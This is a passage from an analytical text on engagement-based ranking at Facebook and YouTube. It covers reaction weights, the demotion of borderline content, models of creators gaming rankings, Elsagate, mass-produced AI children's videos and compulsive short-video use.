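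Activity unsurprisingly held up. Each week, people clicked "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry clicks would have supplied less than 2% of the points from all three. Angry clicks mattered because they were concentrated on particular posts.

The change also left the larger incentive in place. With "angry" at 0, "love" at 2 and the other 2018 weights unchanged, the quarrel in the example would still outscore the family photo, 474 to 360, because of its comments. Poland's far-right Confederation party, whose social media chief said it was "good with emotional messages", hadn't noticed much impact a year later.

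Demoting a post did little if its score was very high. The average post scored a few hundred points, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. A post with a billion points would still rank far above everything else in the feed if its score were halved.

### Facebook's reply

Facebook denied that it had introduced MSI carelessly. A spokeswoman told Metz that likes, comments and shares had already counted before 2018, and that the company had run three tests of the new scale on a subset of users before launch. Like the holdouts described earlier, those tests couldn't show what publishers and parties would produce once they learned what the new ranking rewarded. The complaints from BuzzFeed and Poland were about what was produced in response to the ranking.

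The company also denied that it had divided society. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The spokesperson cited research showing that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing long before Facebook existed. Another spokesperson argued that Facebook can't be the chief cause of polarization because polarization isn't rising everywhere Facebook is popular.

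That is a good argument against blaming Facebook for most political division, but it doesn't address the narrower finding that MSI rewarded hostile and false posts, which could be true even if nobody's opinions changed. Experiments during the 2020 American election support both points. Fortune (2023) reports that people saw significantly less news from untrustworthy sources when researchers removed reshared posts from their feeds, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

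### Removing comments and shares from political ranking

Facebook had declined to put less emphasis on comments and shares across the whole feed, but it eventually did so for political posts. Stepanov was one of the two executives who announced the policy (Stepanov and Gupta, *Political Content in Feeds*, 2021). In February 2021, the company began showing less political content to a small share of users in a few countries, saying that people wanted less of it. In August, it said it was putting less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback. It extended the policy worldwide in July 2022.

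"Less emphasis" understated the change. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes a Wall Street Journal report on a later internal document, in which staff wrote, "We take away all weight" for predicted comments and shares. In the running example, the quarrel would score 9, counting only its 30 likes from strangers. People used Facebook less, but the company kept the change. According to Stepanov and Gupta, people in the tests said in surveys that they saw less content they didn't find valuable.

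In late 2021, Zuckerberg and the board went further and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. This reduced views of established news publishers more than views of outlets that users considered less trustworthy, and complaints about misinformation rose. An internal presentation warned that most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting, and that they disliked divisiveness and misinformation. The share of American users who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed at about 60%. Zuckerberg dropped the plan by the end of June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite 'high and inefficient' costs*.

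Removing predicted comments and shares from the ranking of political posts stops rewarding them for provoking arguments, but still lets them rank on other grounds. A blanket demotion lowers a careful report on a court ruling along with the arguments about it.

Italian politicians lost much of their audience during this period. Giglietto (2026), in *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, studied more than 2.5 million posts by Italian politicians and by fringe accounts known for attacking institutions and vaccines. For members of parliament who served throughout, average views per post fell 72%, from about 53,000 to 15,000. The decline began in the autumn of 2021, about ten months before Facebook announced the worldwide change. Views per post fell less for the fringe accounts, which also posted more often, so their total weekly reach grew.

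Giglietto infers the policy's effect from when these trends changed, without a comparison group unaffected by the policy. Elections and shifts in public interest could account for part of the decline. But views also rose after the company reversed the policy, which strengthens the case.

### Political posts since January 2025

Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, announced that reversal on 7 January 2025. Under its current policy, set out in *Our Approach to Political Content* and last updated that September, Meta treats political content "more like other types of content". It may recommend political posts from accounts people don't follow, and users can adjust how much they see. By Giglietto's measure, Italian members' views per post recovered to 65% of their earlier level.

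Meta has not made clear whether predicted comments and shares count again for political posts. Iyer (2025) raised this question in *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, a week after the announcement. Iyer, who had worked at Meta for more than four years, thought the ranking change was likely to matter more than the end of fact-checking, which got most of the attention. He also asked whether Meta would undo the limits it had placed on reshared content in countries such as Ethiopia.

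The old incentive may have returned at least in part. In its general description of the feed, Meta lists comments, reshares and likes among the signals that help it predict what people will find meaningful. If it now treats political posts like any others, those signals should apply to them too. Meta doesn't publish their weights, so outsiders can't tell whether a political quarrel would again outrank a family photo.

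## Engagement near the policy line and the demotion of borderline content

The political quarrel that outranked a family photo broke none of Facebook's rules. Ten months after the switch to MSI, Mark Zuckerberg argued that such posts fit a general pattern in which people engage more with a post, on average, as it gets close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He made the argument in a note of 15 November 2018, *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, which the Dutch health ministry later released in full among its emails (VWS, 2020). Facebook's research suggested that the pattern held wherever the company drew the line.

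Borderline content is material that comes close to breaking a platform's rules without breaking them. Zuckerberg's examples included sexually suggestive photos that do not contain nudity and offensive posts that do not meet Facebook's definition of hate speech.

### Two curves and a penalty

Zuckerberg illustrated the argument with two curves. The first showed engagement rising as posts approached the policy line, and the second showed the pattern Facebook wanted, with distribution falling as posts became more sensational. To produce the second pattern, the company would train classifiers to predict how close a post was to the line and demote it more the closer it came. On a call with reporters that day, transcribed by Facebook (2018), Zuckerberg said the same approach would apply to the groups and pages that Facebook recommended.

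He rejected the simpler remedy of stricter rules. If engagement always peaks just inside the line, moving the line gives people a reason to approach the new one.

A hypothetical example shows how large the penalty has to be. Suppose a harmless post gets 100 interactions per 1,000 viewers, a post at the policy line gets 200, and engagement rises evenly in between. Without a penalty, each post would reach 1,000 people. The platform multiplies that reach by a number that is 1 for a harmless post and falls evenly as posts approach the line, where it is 0.5 under a mild penalty and 0 under a strict one.

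| Closeness to the line | Interactions, no penalty | Interactions, mild penalty | Interactions, strict penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 125 | 109 | 94 |
| 0.50 | 150 | 113 | 75 |
| 0.75 | 175 | 109 | 44 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

The mild penalty cancels the advantage of a post at the line, but interactions still rise until closeness reaches 0.5, so posters still have an incentive to be moderately provocative. Under the strict penalty, any move towards the line reduces a post's interactions. In general, the incentive reverses where the multiplier starts to fall faster, in percentage terms, than engagement rises.

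Even the strict penalty may be too weak, because a feed ranked by engagement already shows engaging posts to more people. If reach grows in proportion to predicted engagement before the penalty applies, a post one third of the way to the line gets about 119 interactions, again more than the harmless post.

Real systems may also apply penalties in steps. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) describes a Facebook classifier for violence and incitement that hides posts above one score and deletes those above a higher one. A post just under either threshold escapes that threshold's penalty, so people have a reason to post content close to it too.

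### When the classifier is wrong

The platform can only penalize a post's predicted closeness to the policy line. Suppose a news report quotes the slogans shouted during a hate crime. Its true closeness is 0.25, but the classifier scores it at 0.75. Under the strict penalty, the report gets 31 interactions instead of the 94 it would get if scored correctly. If the classifier instead scores a post at 0.25 when its true closeness is 0.75, that post gets 131 interactions, more than any harmless post.

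People can still get more interactions by aiming for the line if the classifier misses enough posts. A harmless post gets 100 interactions, while a post at the line gets 200 if the classifier misses it. Under the strict penalty, a caught post gets none, so aiming for the line gets more interactions on average only if the classifier misses more than half of these posts. Under the mild penalty, a caught post still gets 100, so aiming for the line gets more on average if the classifier misses any.

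False alarms are a particular problem because borderline content is rare. If 1% of 100,000 videos are borderline, and a classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the rest, it demotes 900 borderline videos and 1,980 harmless ones. Human reviewers make mistakes too. Zuckerberg acknowledged in the 2018 note that, for some types of content, Facebook's reviewers made the wrong call more than one time in ten. They were deciding whether a post broke a rule, which is probably easier than judging how close it came to breaking one.

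### Evidence for the curve

Facebook published no data with the curves. Zuckerberg wrote that suggestive photos had drawn more engagement before the company began demoting them, but he did not say how much more. He said only that the pattern "may" apply to groups and pages.

Most of the other evidence is about low-quality content rather than content that comes close to breaking a rule. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2019 in which posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality under the company's own scoring system. In another internal analysis, based on user surveys, posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, were more likely than average to be judged "bad for the world" and less likely to be judged "good for the world". Many participants in the workshop had found similar relationships at their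 own companies, though not for every kind of content.

Correlations like these can be misleading if they cover only posts that people saw. Suppose half of all posts are engaging, whatever their quality, and a feed shows any post that is either good or engaging. All of the bad posts it shows will be engaging, because it leaves out those that are both bad and dull, but only half of the good posts will be. Quality and engagement will appear to conflict even though they are unrelated. The workshop participants knew of this problem but still thought there was often enough evidence of a real conflict.

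The claim that the pattern recurs wherever Facebook draws the line is harder to check. People may simply respond to sensational material, in which case engagement will be highest just inside any line, or they may be drawn to whatever is nearly forbidden, in which case the peak should move when the rule does. Comparing engagement with similar posts before and after a rule change could help separate these explanations, but Facebook didn't publish such a comparison with the note.

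YouTube disputes the curve for its own platform. In a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Goodrow denies there is evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and reports that most viewers don't want them recommended. His example is flat-earth videos, which he says far outnumber uploaded videos claiming the Earth is round but average far fewer views. That's a poor test, because YouTube had been demoting flat-earth videos for two years and a video's views depend partly on how often YouTube recommends it. His better evidence is that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, apparently the "trashy" ones described earlier, watch time ended up 0.5% higher after two and a half months.

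Both companies could be right, since they measure different things. An offensive post may provoke a quick comment from someone who wouldn't watch ten minutes of the same material.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials, with 200,000 users, that made offensive content less visible on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Neither trial significantly changed how often people visited, how much they read or how much they posted. This is consistent with Zuckerberg's curve, because people may engage heavily with an offensive post when they see one and turn to something else when they don't. The results suggest that a platform can demote such posts without losing much activity.

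The trials are less encouraging about the incentive Zuckerberg wanted to change, because people also kept writing offensive posts at about the same rate. But someone complaining about a neighbour probably cares less about reach than a publisher whose income depends on it.

### YouTube's 2019 demotion

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that were borderline or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as by promoting a phony miracle cure for a serious illness. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of the content on the site, and it began with a very small set of videos in the United States. The videos stayed up and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

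Outside raters followed public guidelines to assess whether a video was inaccurate or misleading, insensitive or intolerant, and harmful or potentially harmful. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, each rated video received up to nine opinions, and medical doctors advised on videos about treatments. YouTube trained its classifier models on the raters' consensus and used them to review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.

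The resulting score is a quality signal. Goodrow points out that someone may be very satisfied with a flat-earth video that YouTube still doesn't want to recommend. The demotion therefore overrides both what users do and what they say they like. It serves YouTube's idea of what is good for the public, whereas the move to watch time was supposed to serve the viewer.

YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* says that by June 2019, these videos' watch time from recommendations had dropped by more than 50% in the United States. The version on Google's India blog (2019) gives the same percentage for views instead of watch time. In December, after more than 30 changes, YouTube reported an average drop of 70% in watch time between January, when it first took action, and a four-week period in September and October.

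The 70% figure covers only recommendations to people who weren't subscribed to the channel. Suppose borderline videos had 100 hours of watch time, 40 of them from such recommendations. A 70% drop would cut those 40 hours to 12, so total watch time for borderline videos would fall by 28%. YouTube didn't publish the figures needed to calculate the actual fall in the total. Firstpost's *YouTube announces 70 percent decline in watch time of borderline content* pointed out that the company hadn't revealed how many videos it was recommending before or after. YouTube also decides which videos count as borderline, so a video that its classifier misses could spread widely without affecting the percentage.

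By March 2021, YouTube had extended the demotion to every market where it operated. Goodrow set a goal of keeping recommended views of borderline content below 0.5% of all views. This goal may not be demanding, since YouTube had said in 2019 that borderline viewing from all sources in the United States was "a fraction of 1%" of what people watched.

A later statement made the results sound much stronger. Tubefilter quotes Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, as saying in February 2022 that "significantly below 1%" of views on borderline content came from recommendations. Suppose 500 of every 100,000 views on YouTube are of borderline videos. If the 1% refers to all views, as in Goodrow's goal, all 500 could have come from recommendations. If it refers only to views of borderline videos, fewer than five could have.

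### Who watches extreme videos

Outside researchers have tried to find out whether YouTube's recommendations lead people to extreme videos. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* explains why this is difficult. People can donate their watch histories, but a history reflects both what the viewer wanted and what YouTube offered. Researchers can instead use software to collect recommendations, but these show only what YouTube offers, not what a person would have chosen.

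Researchers at New York University audited the recommendations real users received. Angwin, who interviewed one of them, Megan Brown, for the news site The Markup, quotes the study as finding evidence of a "(very) mild ideological echo chamber", meaning that recommendations leaned slightly towards the viewer's own politics. Whether YouTube leads people to extremist channels is a separate question. Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* reports that, in research conducted after the 2019 change, most users didn't see hateful videos, but YouTube could strengthen the echo chambers of those who did.

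That pattern is consistent with how the demotion works, since YouTube can still recommend a channel's borderline videos to its subscribers. Goodrow says that borderline content now gets most of its views from sources other than recommendations to non-subscribers, such as subscriptions, searches and links on other websites. He also cites independent papers that found that people's political viewing on YouTube reflects preferences visible in their other online habits.

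The finding that most extreme viewing comes from subscribers doesn't rule out the recommender's influence. Someone may have discovered a channel through a recommendation in 2017, come to like it and subscribed. A study of that person's viewing in 2020 would attribute it to the subscription, even if the earlier recommendations had changed their preferences.

An audit made after 2019 also can't show by itself that the demotion worked. If it finds few recommendations of extreme videos, such recommendations may have been rare all along. Researchers would need to use the same method before and after the change and separate the demotion's effect from the effects of YouTube's many other ranking changes. Popular Science noted that there was little public evidence for the company's claims.

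### Secret penalties

Authors can see when a platform has removed a post, but a demoted post looks much like an unpopular one. An author who suspects a mistaken demotion may therefore have no evidence of it.

The category is also vague. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) calls borderline content a "nebulous class" that YouTube declines to define in detail. When Gizmodo asked for a definition, a spokesperson answered, "We don't determine what is borderline under our policies", and referred to the external raters. This answer was evasive because YouTube chose what to ask the raters, trained the models on their answers and decided what to do with the scores.

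Platforms can publish the categories of content they demote without publishing the exact thresholds, which they have a reason to keep private because anyone who knows a threshold can stay just below it. Facebook did this in 2021, when it released a list of the content it demoted. In *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines*, Stepanov (2021) promised to update the list regularly. Readers can also use the list to track what the company later dropped.

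### Demotions in 2025 and 2026

Meta no longer demotes borderline content for all users of the Facebook feed. The change log in Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* (2025) shows that the company stopped demoting borderline vaccine posts in June 2023 and removed the whole borderline guideline that October, in favour of "a personalized ranking approach". According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025), Facebook now makes such content less visible "for those who prefer not to see it". Meta's *Lowering distribution of problematic content* (2024) says that users can strengthen many of the company's demotions or turn them off.

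This was partly the original plan, since in 2018 Zuckerberg had promised a control that would reduce borderline content by default but let people choose otherwise. Personalization respects users' different tastes, but it weakens the incentive he wanted to create. In the earlier example, if two in five viewers never see posts at the line and the other three see them without any penalty, such a post still collects 120 interactions, more than a harmless one. The personalized penalty would have to cover more than half of the audience before a post at the line got fewer interactions than a harmless one. If Meta relies on engagement to learn who prefers not to see these posts, it will also misjudge the people Zuckerberg described, who engage with posts they dislike.

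In July 2025, Meta removed another fourteen guidelines, including those on sensationalist health posts, suspicious virality and ad farms, which are websites filled with ads. The log includes a reason for only one of the removals. Six months earlier, Zuckerberg had said that content moderation had reached a point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *Transcript*). That complaint could explain some of the removals, but it is a poor explanation for removing the ad-farm guideline. The ad-farm penalty was one of the two quality terms that mattered most in Facebook's 2019 holdout, whose users ended up less active.

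Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of content in the last quarter of 2025, although a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. That figure doesn't cover mistaken demotions.

It is less clear whether YouTube still demotes borderline videos as it did in 2019, because its page on limiting misinformation describes the demotion but is undated. The company has, however, changed its threshold for removing videos. Boston University's *YouTube Is the Latest Media Platform to Loosen Content Moderation* discusses a June 2025 New York Times report that YouTube had relaxed its rules for videos in the public interest. Moderators could now leave such a video up if as much as half of it broke the rules, up from a quarter. According to Naidu's *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (2025),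 YouTube gave fuller criteria in December for exempting such material from several of its policies, including those on hate speech and misinformation.

Some videos that YouTube would once have removed can therefore stay up. If YouTube still demotes borderline videos and its classifier labels these as borderline, they will mostly reach subscribers and people who search for them or follow a link. If the public-interest exception also exempts them from demotion, YouTube could recommend them to anyone.

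## Creators' adaptation and the Elsagate episode

Zuckerberg hoped that penalizing borderline posts would change what people posted. Creators had already been adapting to rankings for years, changing what they produced because of what the ranking rewarded. The reply girls and Upworthy's imitators did this, and some political parties said they did too.

Creators' adaptation strengthens optimization because a platform can only pick from existing items, while creators can make new ones designed to score well. In the earlier calculation with quality and bait, a platform that picked the best-scoring of ten items gave the user an expected value of 0.35. If every creator adds one unit of bait, the platform still picks the same item, and its expected score rises from 2.18 to 3.18. The user's expected value falls to about −0.92, much worse than when the platform picks from 1,000 of the original items,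 even though it hasn't changed how it ranks items.

Buying views differs from creators' adaptation because bought views are false records of what people did. A platform can correct the count by deleting them. When creators adapt, real people watch, so there are no false views to delete. YouTube bans artificially inflated views, likes and watch time under a separate heading from its rules on repetitive and copied videos.

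### A game between creators

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study creators who can raise engagement in two ways. Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality, q, and its amount of gaming, g, which covers tricks such as a sensational headline or an insult. In the simplest version of the model,

engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

value to the user = q − g/t + α

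γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so creators can get engagement with less effort by gaming than by improving quality. t is the user's tolerance for gaming, and α is how much better an item made with no effort is for the user than doing something else.

All the creators choose their content at the same time and pay their costs. A user then arrives, and the platform excludes any item that would make this user worse off than leaving the platform would. It shows the remaining item with the highest engagement, and that item's creator earns 1. Immorlica and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no creator could do better by changing only their own strategy. Creators have to randomize, because a rival could beat a predictable creator with slightly higher engagement.

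Since gaming takes less effort than improving quality, creators use as much of it as the user will tolerate. Once g reaches αt, each further unit of gaming would drive the user away unless quality also rose by 1/t. The items with the most gaming therefore also have the most quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for users who all have the same tolerance. If tolerances differ, the pattern holds among the items aimed at each type of user but not necessarily across all items.

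The table applies their formulas to two creators, with α and t both set to 1. It shows averages for the item the user sees.

| Platform ranks by | Cost of gaming, γ | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Quality | either | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

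Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are identical and α is positive, ranking by engagement is worse for the user than choosing at random. Under random choice, creators make no effort, but the user still gets an item worth 1. Under engagement ranking, creators add gaming until it has used up most or all of that value. If α is zero or negative, both methods leave the user with nothing.

Quality also falls as gaming gets harder, because creators put more of their effort into gaming. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would make gaming easier. That is a weak argument for transparency from the user's point of view. When γ drops from 0.5 to 0 in the example, quality rises almost fivefold, but gaming increases so much that the user's value falls to zero.

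When users differ widely in tolerance, engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than quality ranking, because each creator aims at one small group, can expect to win few users, and invests little. This doesn't happen when users are alike. The ranking's effect on users also depends on the audience. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two types of user in which users do better under engagement ranking than under random choice.

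The model assumes that users can judge an item before they consume it. This is its least realistic assumption, because clickbait works on people who can't tell in advance what they will get. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge the simplification, which limits how much users in the model can lose in a way that doesn't apply to real viewers.

One test of the link between gaming and quality used a survey in which 1,730 people rated tweets from their own feeds. The test measured gaming by how angry a tweet's author seemed and quality by the tweet's number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are a poor measure of quality here because they are themselves a form of engagement, so the result may only mean that angry tweets attract likes.

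### Weights and wasted effort

A platform that expects creators to respond might put less weight on signals they can easily raise. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) finds that this may help creators without helping users.

In their model, two producers compete to be ranked first for one user, and one producer's item is truly better. The platform ranks them with a value function, in which each prediction combines the item's true value, a bias specific to that behaviour, random error, and whatever effort the producer has put into attracting it. A behaviour is value-faithful if users do it much more on the better item. The weights that are best for the user are proportional to

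value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction error

Suppose likes differ by 0.4 between the better and worse items, with a variance of 0.04, while clicks differ by 0.2, with a variance of 0.01. Dividing each difference by its variance gives 10 for likes and 20 for clicks, so clicks should get twice the weight, although a like is a better sign of value.

The formula doesn't include how easily producers can manipulate a behaviour. The two producers find manipulation equally hard and compete for the same prize, so they put in the same effort and it cancels out. The better item ranks first exactly as often as if neither had tried. But their effort is wasted, and both would be better off if the platform favoured signals that are hard to manipulate.

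This conclusion depends on manipulation leaving the item unchanged. That is roughly true when a creator asks viewers to press "like", but not when a party replaces its policy posts with insults, which is closer to what Immorlica and colleagues describe. A platform therefore has to consider how creators will change their work to raise a signal, as well as how easily they can raise it.

Milli and colleagues also derived weights from data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook and used them to rank popular links from 2017. The top links contained less misinformation and came from better websites than those ranked highest using Facebook's own weights for reactions. But to measure value, they assumed that a "love" reaction shows what users value. And because the links already existed, publishers could not adapt to the new weights. They point out that such adaptation is difficult to test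 because experiments on producers can interfere with those on viewers.

### Elsagate

Elsagate, named after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, was a scandal over YouTube videos that looked like children's entertainment but weren't suitable for children. The videos showed characters such as Peppa Pig in vulgar or violent scenes, according to SiliconANGLE's *YouTube hikes efforts to stamp out creepy videos aimed at children* (2017). Some were low-budget animations and others used actors in costume. They appeared next to real children's programmes, and some got into YouTube Kids, the company's app for young children. The scandal also involved channels that filmed real children in distressing situations.

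The New York Times and the writer James Bridle brought the videos to wide attention in early November 2017. Bridle's essay described titles that combined characters' names with popular search terms. A familiar name helped a video appear in searches and beside the real cartoon. Autoplay, which starts the next video without anyone choosing it, could then take a child from the cartoon to the imitation, and the views earned advertising income.

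Young children are also unusually easy to exploit this way. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, creators have to provide some quality because users leave when an item has too much gaming. If users will tolerate any amount of gaming, creators stop investing in quality. A two-year-old may keep watching, and a parent in the next room may not know there is a reason to stop the video.

YouTube responded on 22 November (Silicon Republic, *YouTube strengthens rules around kids’ videos amid growing concerns*, 2017). In *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube*, Wright reported that the company had terminated more than 50 channels in a week and removed thousands of videos. The company had also removed advertisements from 3 million videos since June and then from another 500,000. According to Tubefilter (2017), the deleted videos together had billions of views, and one of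 the banned channels, Toy Freaks, had 8.5 million subscribers.

These figures don't measure how many disturbing cartoons children saw. Wright attributes the terminations to rules about videos in which real minors may be in danger. The 3.5 million videos that lost advertisements included any video in which family characters behaved violently or offensively, even if it was comedy for adults. Wright also doesn't give the share of views that came from recommendations or autoplay, so the ranking's contribution is uncertain.

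Some people online went further and claimed that an organized network was making the videos to groom children or pass coded messages. That September, a filmmaker had sent the FBI a report alleging that videos showed children in abusive situations. No public evidence has established that such a network was behind the videos. The channels could have become similar without one, because creators who watch the same view counts and earn money from the same advertisements have reason to copy the same formula. Concerns about how particular channels treated the children they filmed didn't depend on the theory.

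### Changing the rewards for children's videos

In December 2017, YouTube said it had begun training machine-learning technology to find videos that raised child-safety concerns. Next TV's *YouTube Boosts Content, Ad Placement, Monitoring* reports that the company also planned to have more than 10,000 people reviewing videos by 2018 and to apply stricter criteria for advertising.

A privacy case had a larger effect on creators' income. In September 2019, Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle claims by the US Federal Trade Commission and New York's attorney general that YouTube had collected children's personal data without parental consent. Creators then had to declare which of their videos were made for children, and in January 2020 YouTube stopped showing personalized advertisements on those videos. Personalized advertisements usually pay more, so the change reduced the incentive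 to mass-produce children's videos, but it also reduced the income from carefully made ones, which cost more to produce.

Under YouTube's current rules, a channel that focuses on low-quality videos for children can lose its advertising income. YouTube's definition of low quality includes videos that are falsely presented as educational, make no sense, put children's characters in inappropriate situations, or repeat popular keywords to attract children. This is a quality signal in the sense used earlier, but it affects creators' pay.

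### Copying what has already worked

Creators can adapt by republishing posts that have already drawn a lot of engagement, which takes almost no effort and avoids most of the risk of failure.

Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook, described this strategy in an October 2019 internal report, which MIT Technology Review published two years later. Groups based mainly in Kosovo and North Macedonia were running large pages aimed at Americans, including Christian and Black Americans, and filling the pages with posts that had already done well elsewhere. The pages reached about 140 million people in the United States each month. Three quarters of those people had never followed any of the pages, and saw the posts because Facebook's ranking put them in their feeds.

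A copied joke is as funny as the original, so engagement may be a fair guide to how much people enjoyed it. But engagement doesn't show who runs the page or what they might publish once they have an audience. Ranking by engagement also rewards the person who copied the post, which weakens the incentive to write new ones.

YouTube's reused-content policy denies income to channels that repost other people's material without adding much, even with the owners' permission.

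### Mass-produced AI video

Video-generating software has also made new material much cheaper to produce. In Brookings (2026), the pediatrician Jenny Radesky describes the result, known as "AI slop", as visually engaging but often meaningless. She says its makers began aiming it at children a year or two earlier.

In *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, Lajka describes a New York Times investigation from February 2026. Journalists played popular children's programmes in a private browser, then reviewed more than 1,000 of the short videos YouTube recommended. Many of the AI videos were presented as lessons for toddlers on the alphabet or animals. In one, a horse with two arms and four legs hatched from an egg. None was longer than about 30 seconds, and many had millions of views.

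In one 15-minute session in a private browser, more than 40% of the videos that followed one from the children's channel CoComelon appeared to contain AI-generated images. YouTube had no viewing history to use, and the session may not be typical. Meevee's *Is AI slop taking over YouTube?* cites an analysis by Kapwing, a video-software company, which classed more than 20% of the videos shown to brand-new users as AI slop. Neither figure measures how much of what children normally watch is made with AI.

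The harm is also uncertain. In April 2026, more than 200 organizations and experts signed a letter saying that these videos distort children's sense of reality and hijack their attention, according to The Republic. But Lajka notes that few studies have yet examined how short videos affect young children. Not all the makers are cynical. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who now makes AI videos for children full time, told the Times that she was following the example of children's television, which also relies on visual effects.

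After the Times sent YouTube five channels as examples, the company stopped all five from earning ad revenue and blocked them from YouTube Kids. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in January YouTube had terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and 35 million subscribers. Those channels averaged almost 300 million views each, so YouTube had let them grow very large before removing them.

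### Rules against making videos for views

YouTube has mostly reworded an existing rule to deal with these videos. Its 2024 policies already denied income to "templated, mass-produced or programmatically generated content". The company renamed the rule "inauthentic content" in July 2025 and "generic or repetitive content" in July 2026, when it said that the rules were the same. Tubefilter (2026) calls the latest update "a communications fix".

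The new wording covers three kinds of video: repetitive ones, "unsatisfying or off-putting" ones, and ones in which AI characters pose as experts on subjects such as health or law. The second kind includes repeated scenes of animals in exaggerated distress. YouTube's Matt Halprin said that channels built on such material can lose their income whether or not they used AI (The Desk, 2026). In March, YouTube had also barred advertising on shocking videos that show young-looking characters, human or not, in distress amid gore or body parts. That rule would cover some of the videos from 2017.

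According to YouTube's policy, creators should make videos to entertain or educate viewers, "rather than for the sole purpose of getting views". The company thus asks creators not to aim for views, even though views largely determine their income. Reviewers can't observe a creator's purpose, so they look for signs of it, such as templates and repetition, which can be misleading. Constantin reports that YouTube's measures have also hurt "faceless" channels, whose human creators never appear on camera. YouTube has begun asking viewers to rate videos as AI slop on a five-point scale. These ratings would let it judge the videos themselves instead of how they were made, though creators doubt the ratings' accuracy.

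Enforcement is also uneven across languages. NDTV's *153 Songs In 30 Days* (2026) describes a three-day test in India that found hundreds of sexually explicit songs in Hindi, Bhojpuri and Punjabi, many of them AI-generated. Some were available to a supervised account set for children aged nine and over. The testers had searched for terms such as "18+ songs", so the test didn't show what YouTube recommends to a child who isn't looking for such songs. But YouTube then offered that account its own playlists, each with more than 50 similar songs. NDTV's *Will Use This Investigation* reports that nearly two dozen of the channels carrying these songs were gone by 5 November, but many others with the same kind of songs remained.

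YouTube is testing a lighter penalty for some channels that would otherwise be terminated immediately for spam. Monitorul de Galati's *YouTube schimbă strategia împotriva canalelor care inundă platforma cu videoclipuri* quotes the company as saying that eligible channels can edit or remove the offending videos. The Romanian newspaper expects creators who merely overused AI to improve, and industrial operators to continue as before and so make themselves easy to identify. But a more attentive operator could vary the template just enough to pass the next review.

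## Compulsive use and the internal evidence on short video

The AI videos that YouTube recommended after children's programmes lasted about 30 seconds at most. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube also show teenagers and adults short videos, one after another, until the viewer leaves. Critics of these feeds often worry more about how hard people find it to stop watching than about what any one video contains.

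### Heavy use, habit and compulsion

Compulsive use is use that a person wants to reduce and has trouble reducing, however many minutes it takes up. A woman who watches for only 20 minutes a day is using the app compulsively if she has deleted it four times because she keeps opening it at work.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, define habit formation as current use increasing future use. Habits aren't necessarily bad, since people can get into the habit of watching things they are glad to have watched. Habit formation does more harm when combined with a self-control problem, which leads people to use an app more than they would have chosen in advance. The economists call this combination addiction.

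Psychiatrists use the word "addiction" more narrowly. The DSM-5, the main American manual for diagnosing mental disorders, recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, in which people persist despite harmful consequences and struggle to control their behaviour. It doesn't recognize social media addiction, and researchers still disagree about how to define it. A person can therefore use an app compulsively without having a diagnosable disorder.

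A harder case is a man who watches short videos for two hours every evening, enjoys them and wants to carry on. His use is heavy and probably habitual, but by the definition above it isn't compulsive. In a 2020 survey of 1,933 American adults by Allcott and colleagues, about 42% wanted no change in how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

The man's approval could rest on a mistake, though. If he thinks he watches for 45 minutes, he hasn't approved of two hours. If he has never tried to stop, he doesn't know whether he would find it hard. The feed may also have changed his tastes until he approved of it, as in the simulations of preference shift. The first two doubts are easy to check by showing him his screen time and asking him to take a week off. If he still wants his two hours after that, calling them compulsive would mean only that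 somebody else disapproves. They could still be bad for him, for example by cutting into his sleep, but he would be accepting that harm rather than failing to control himself.

### Why short video suits an optimizer

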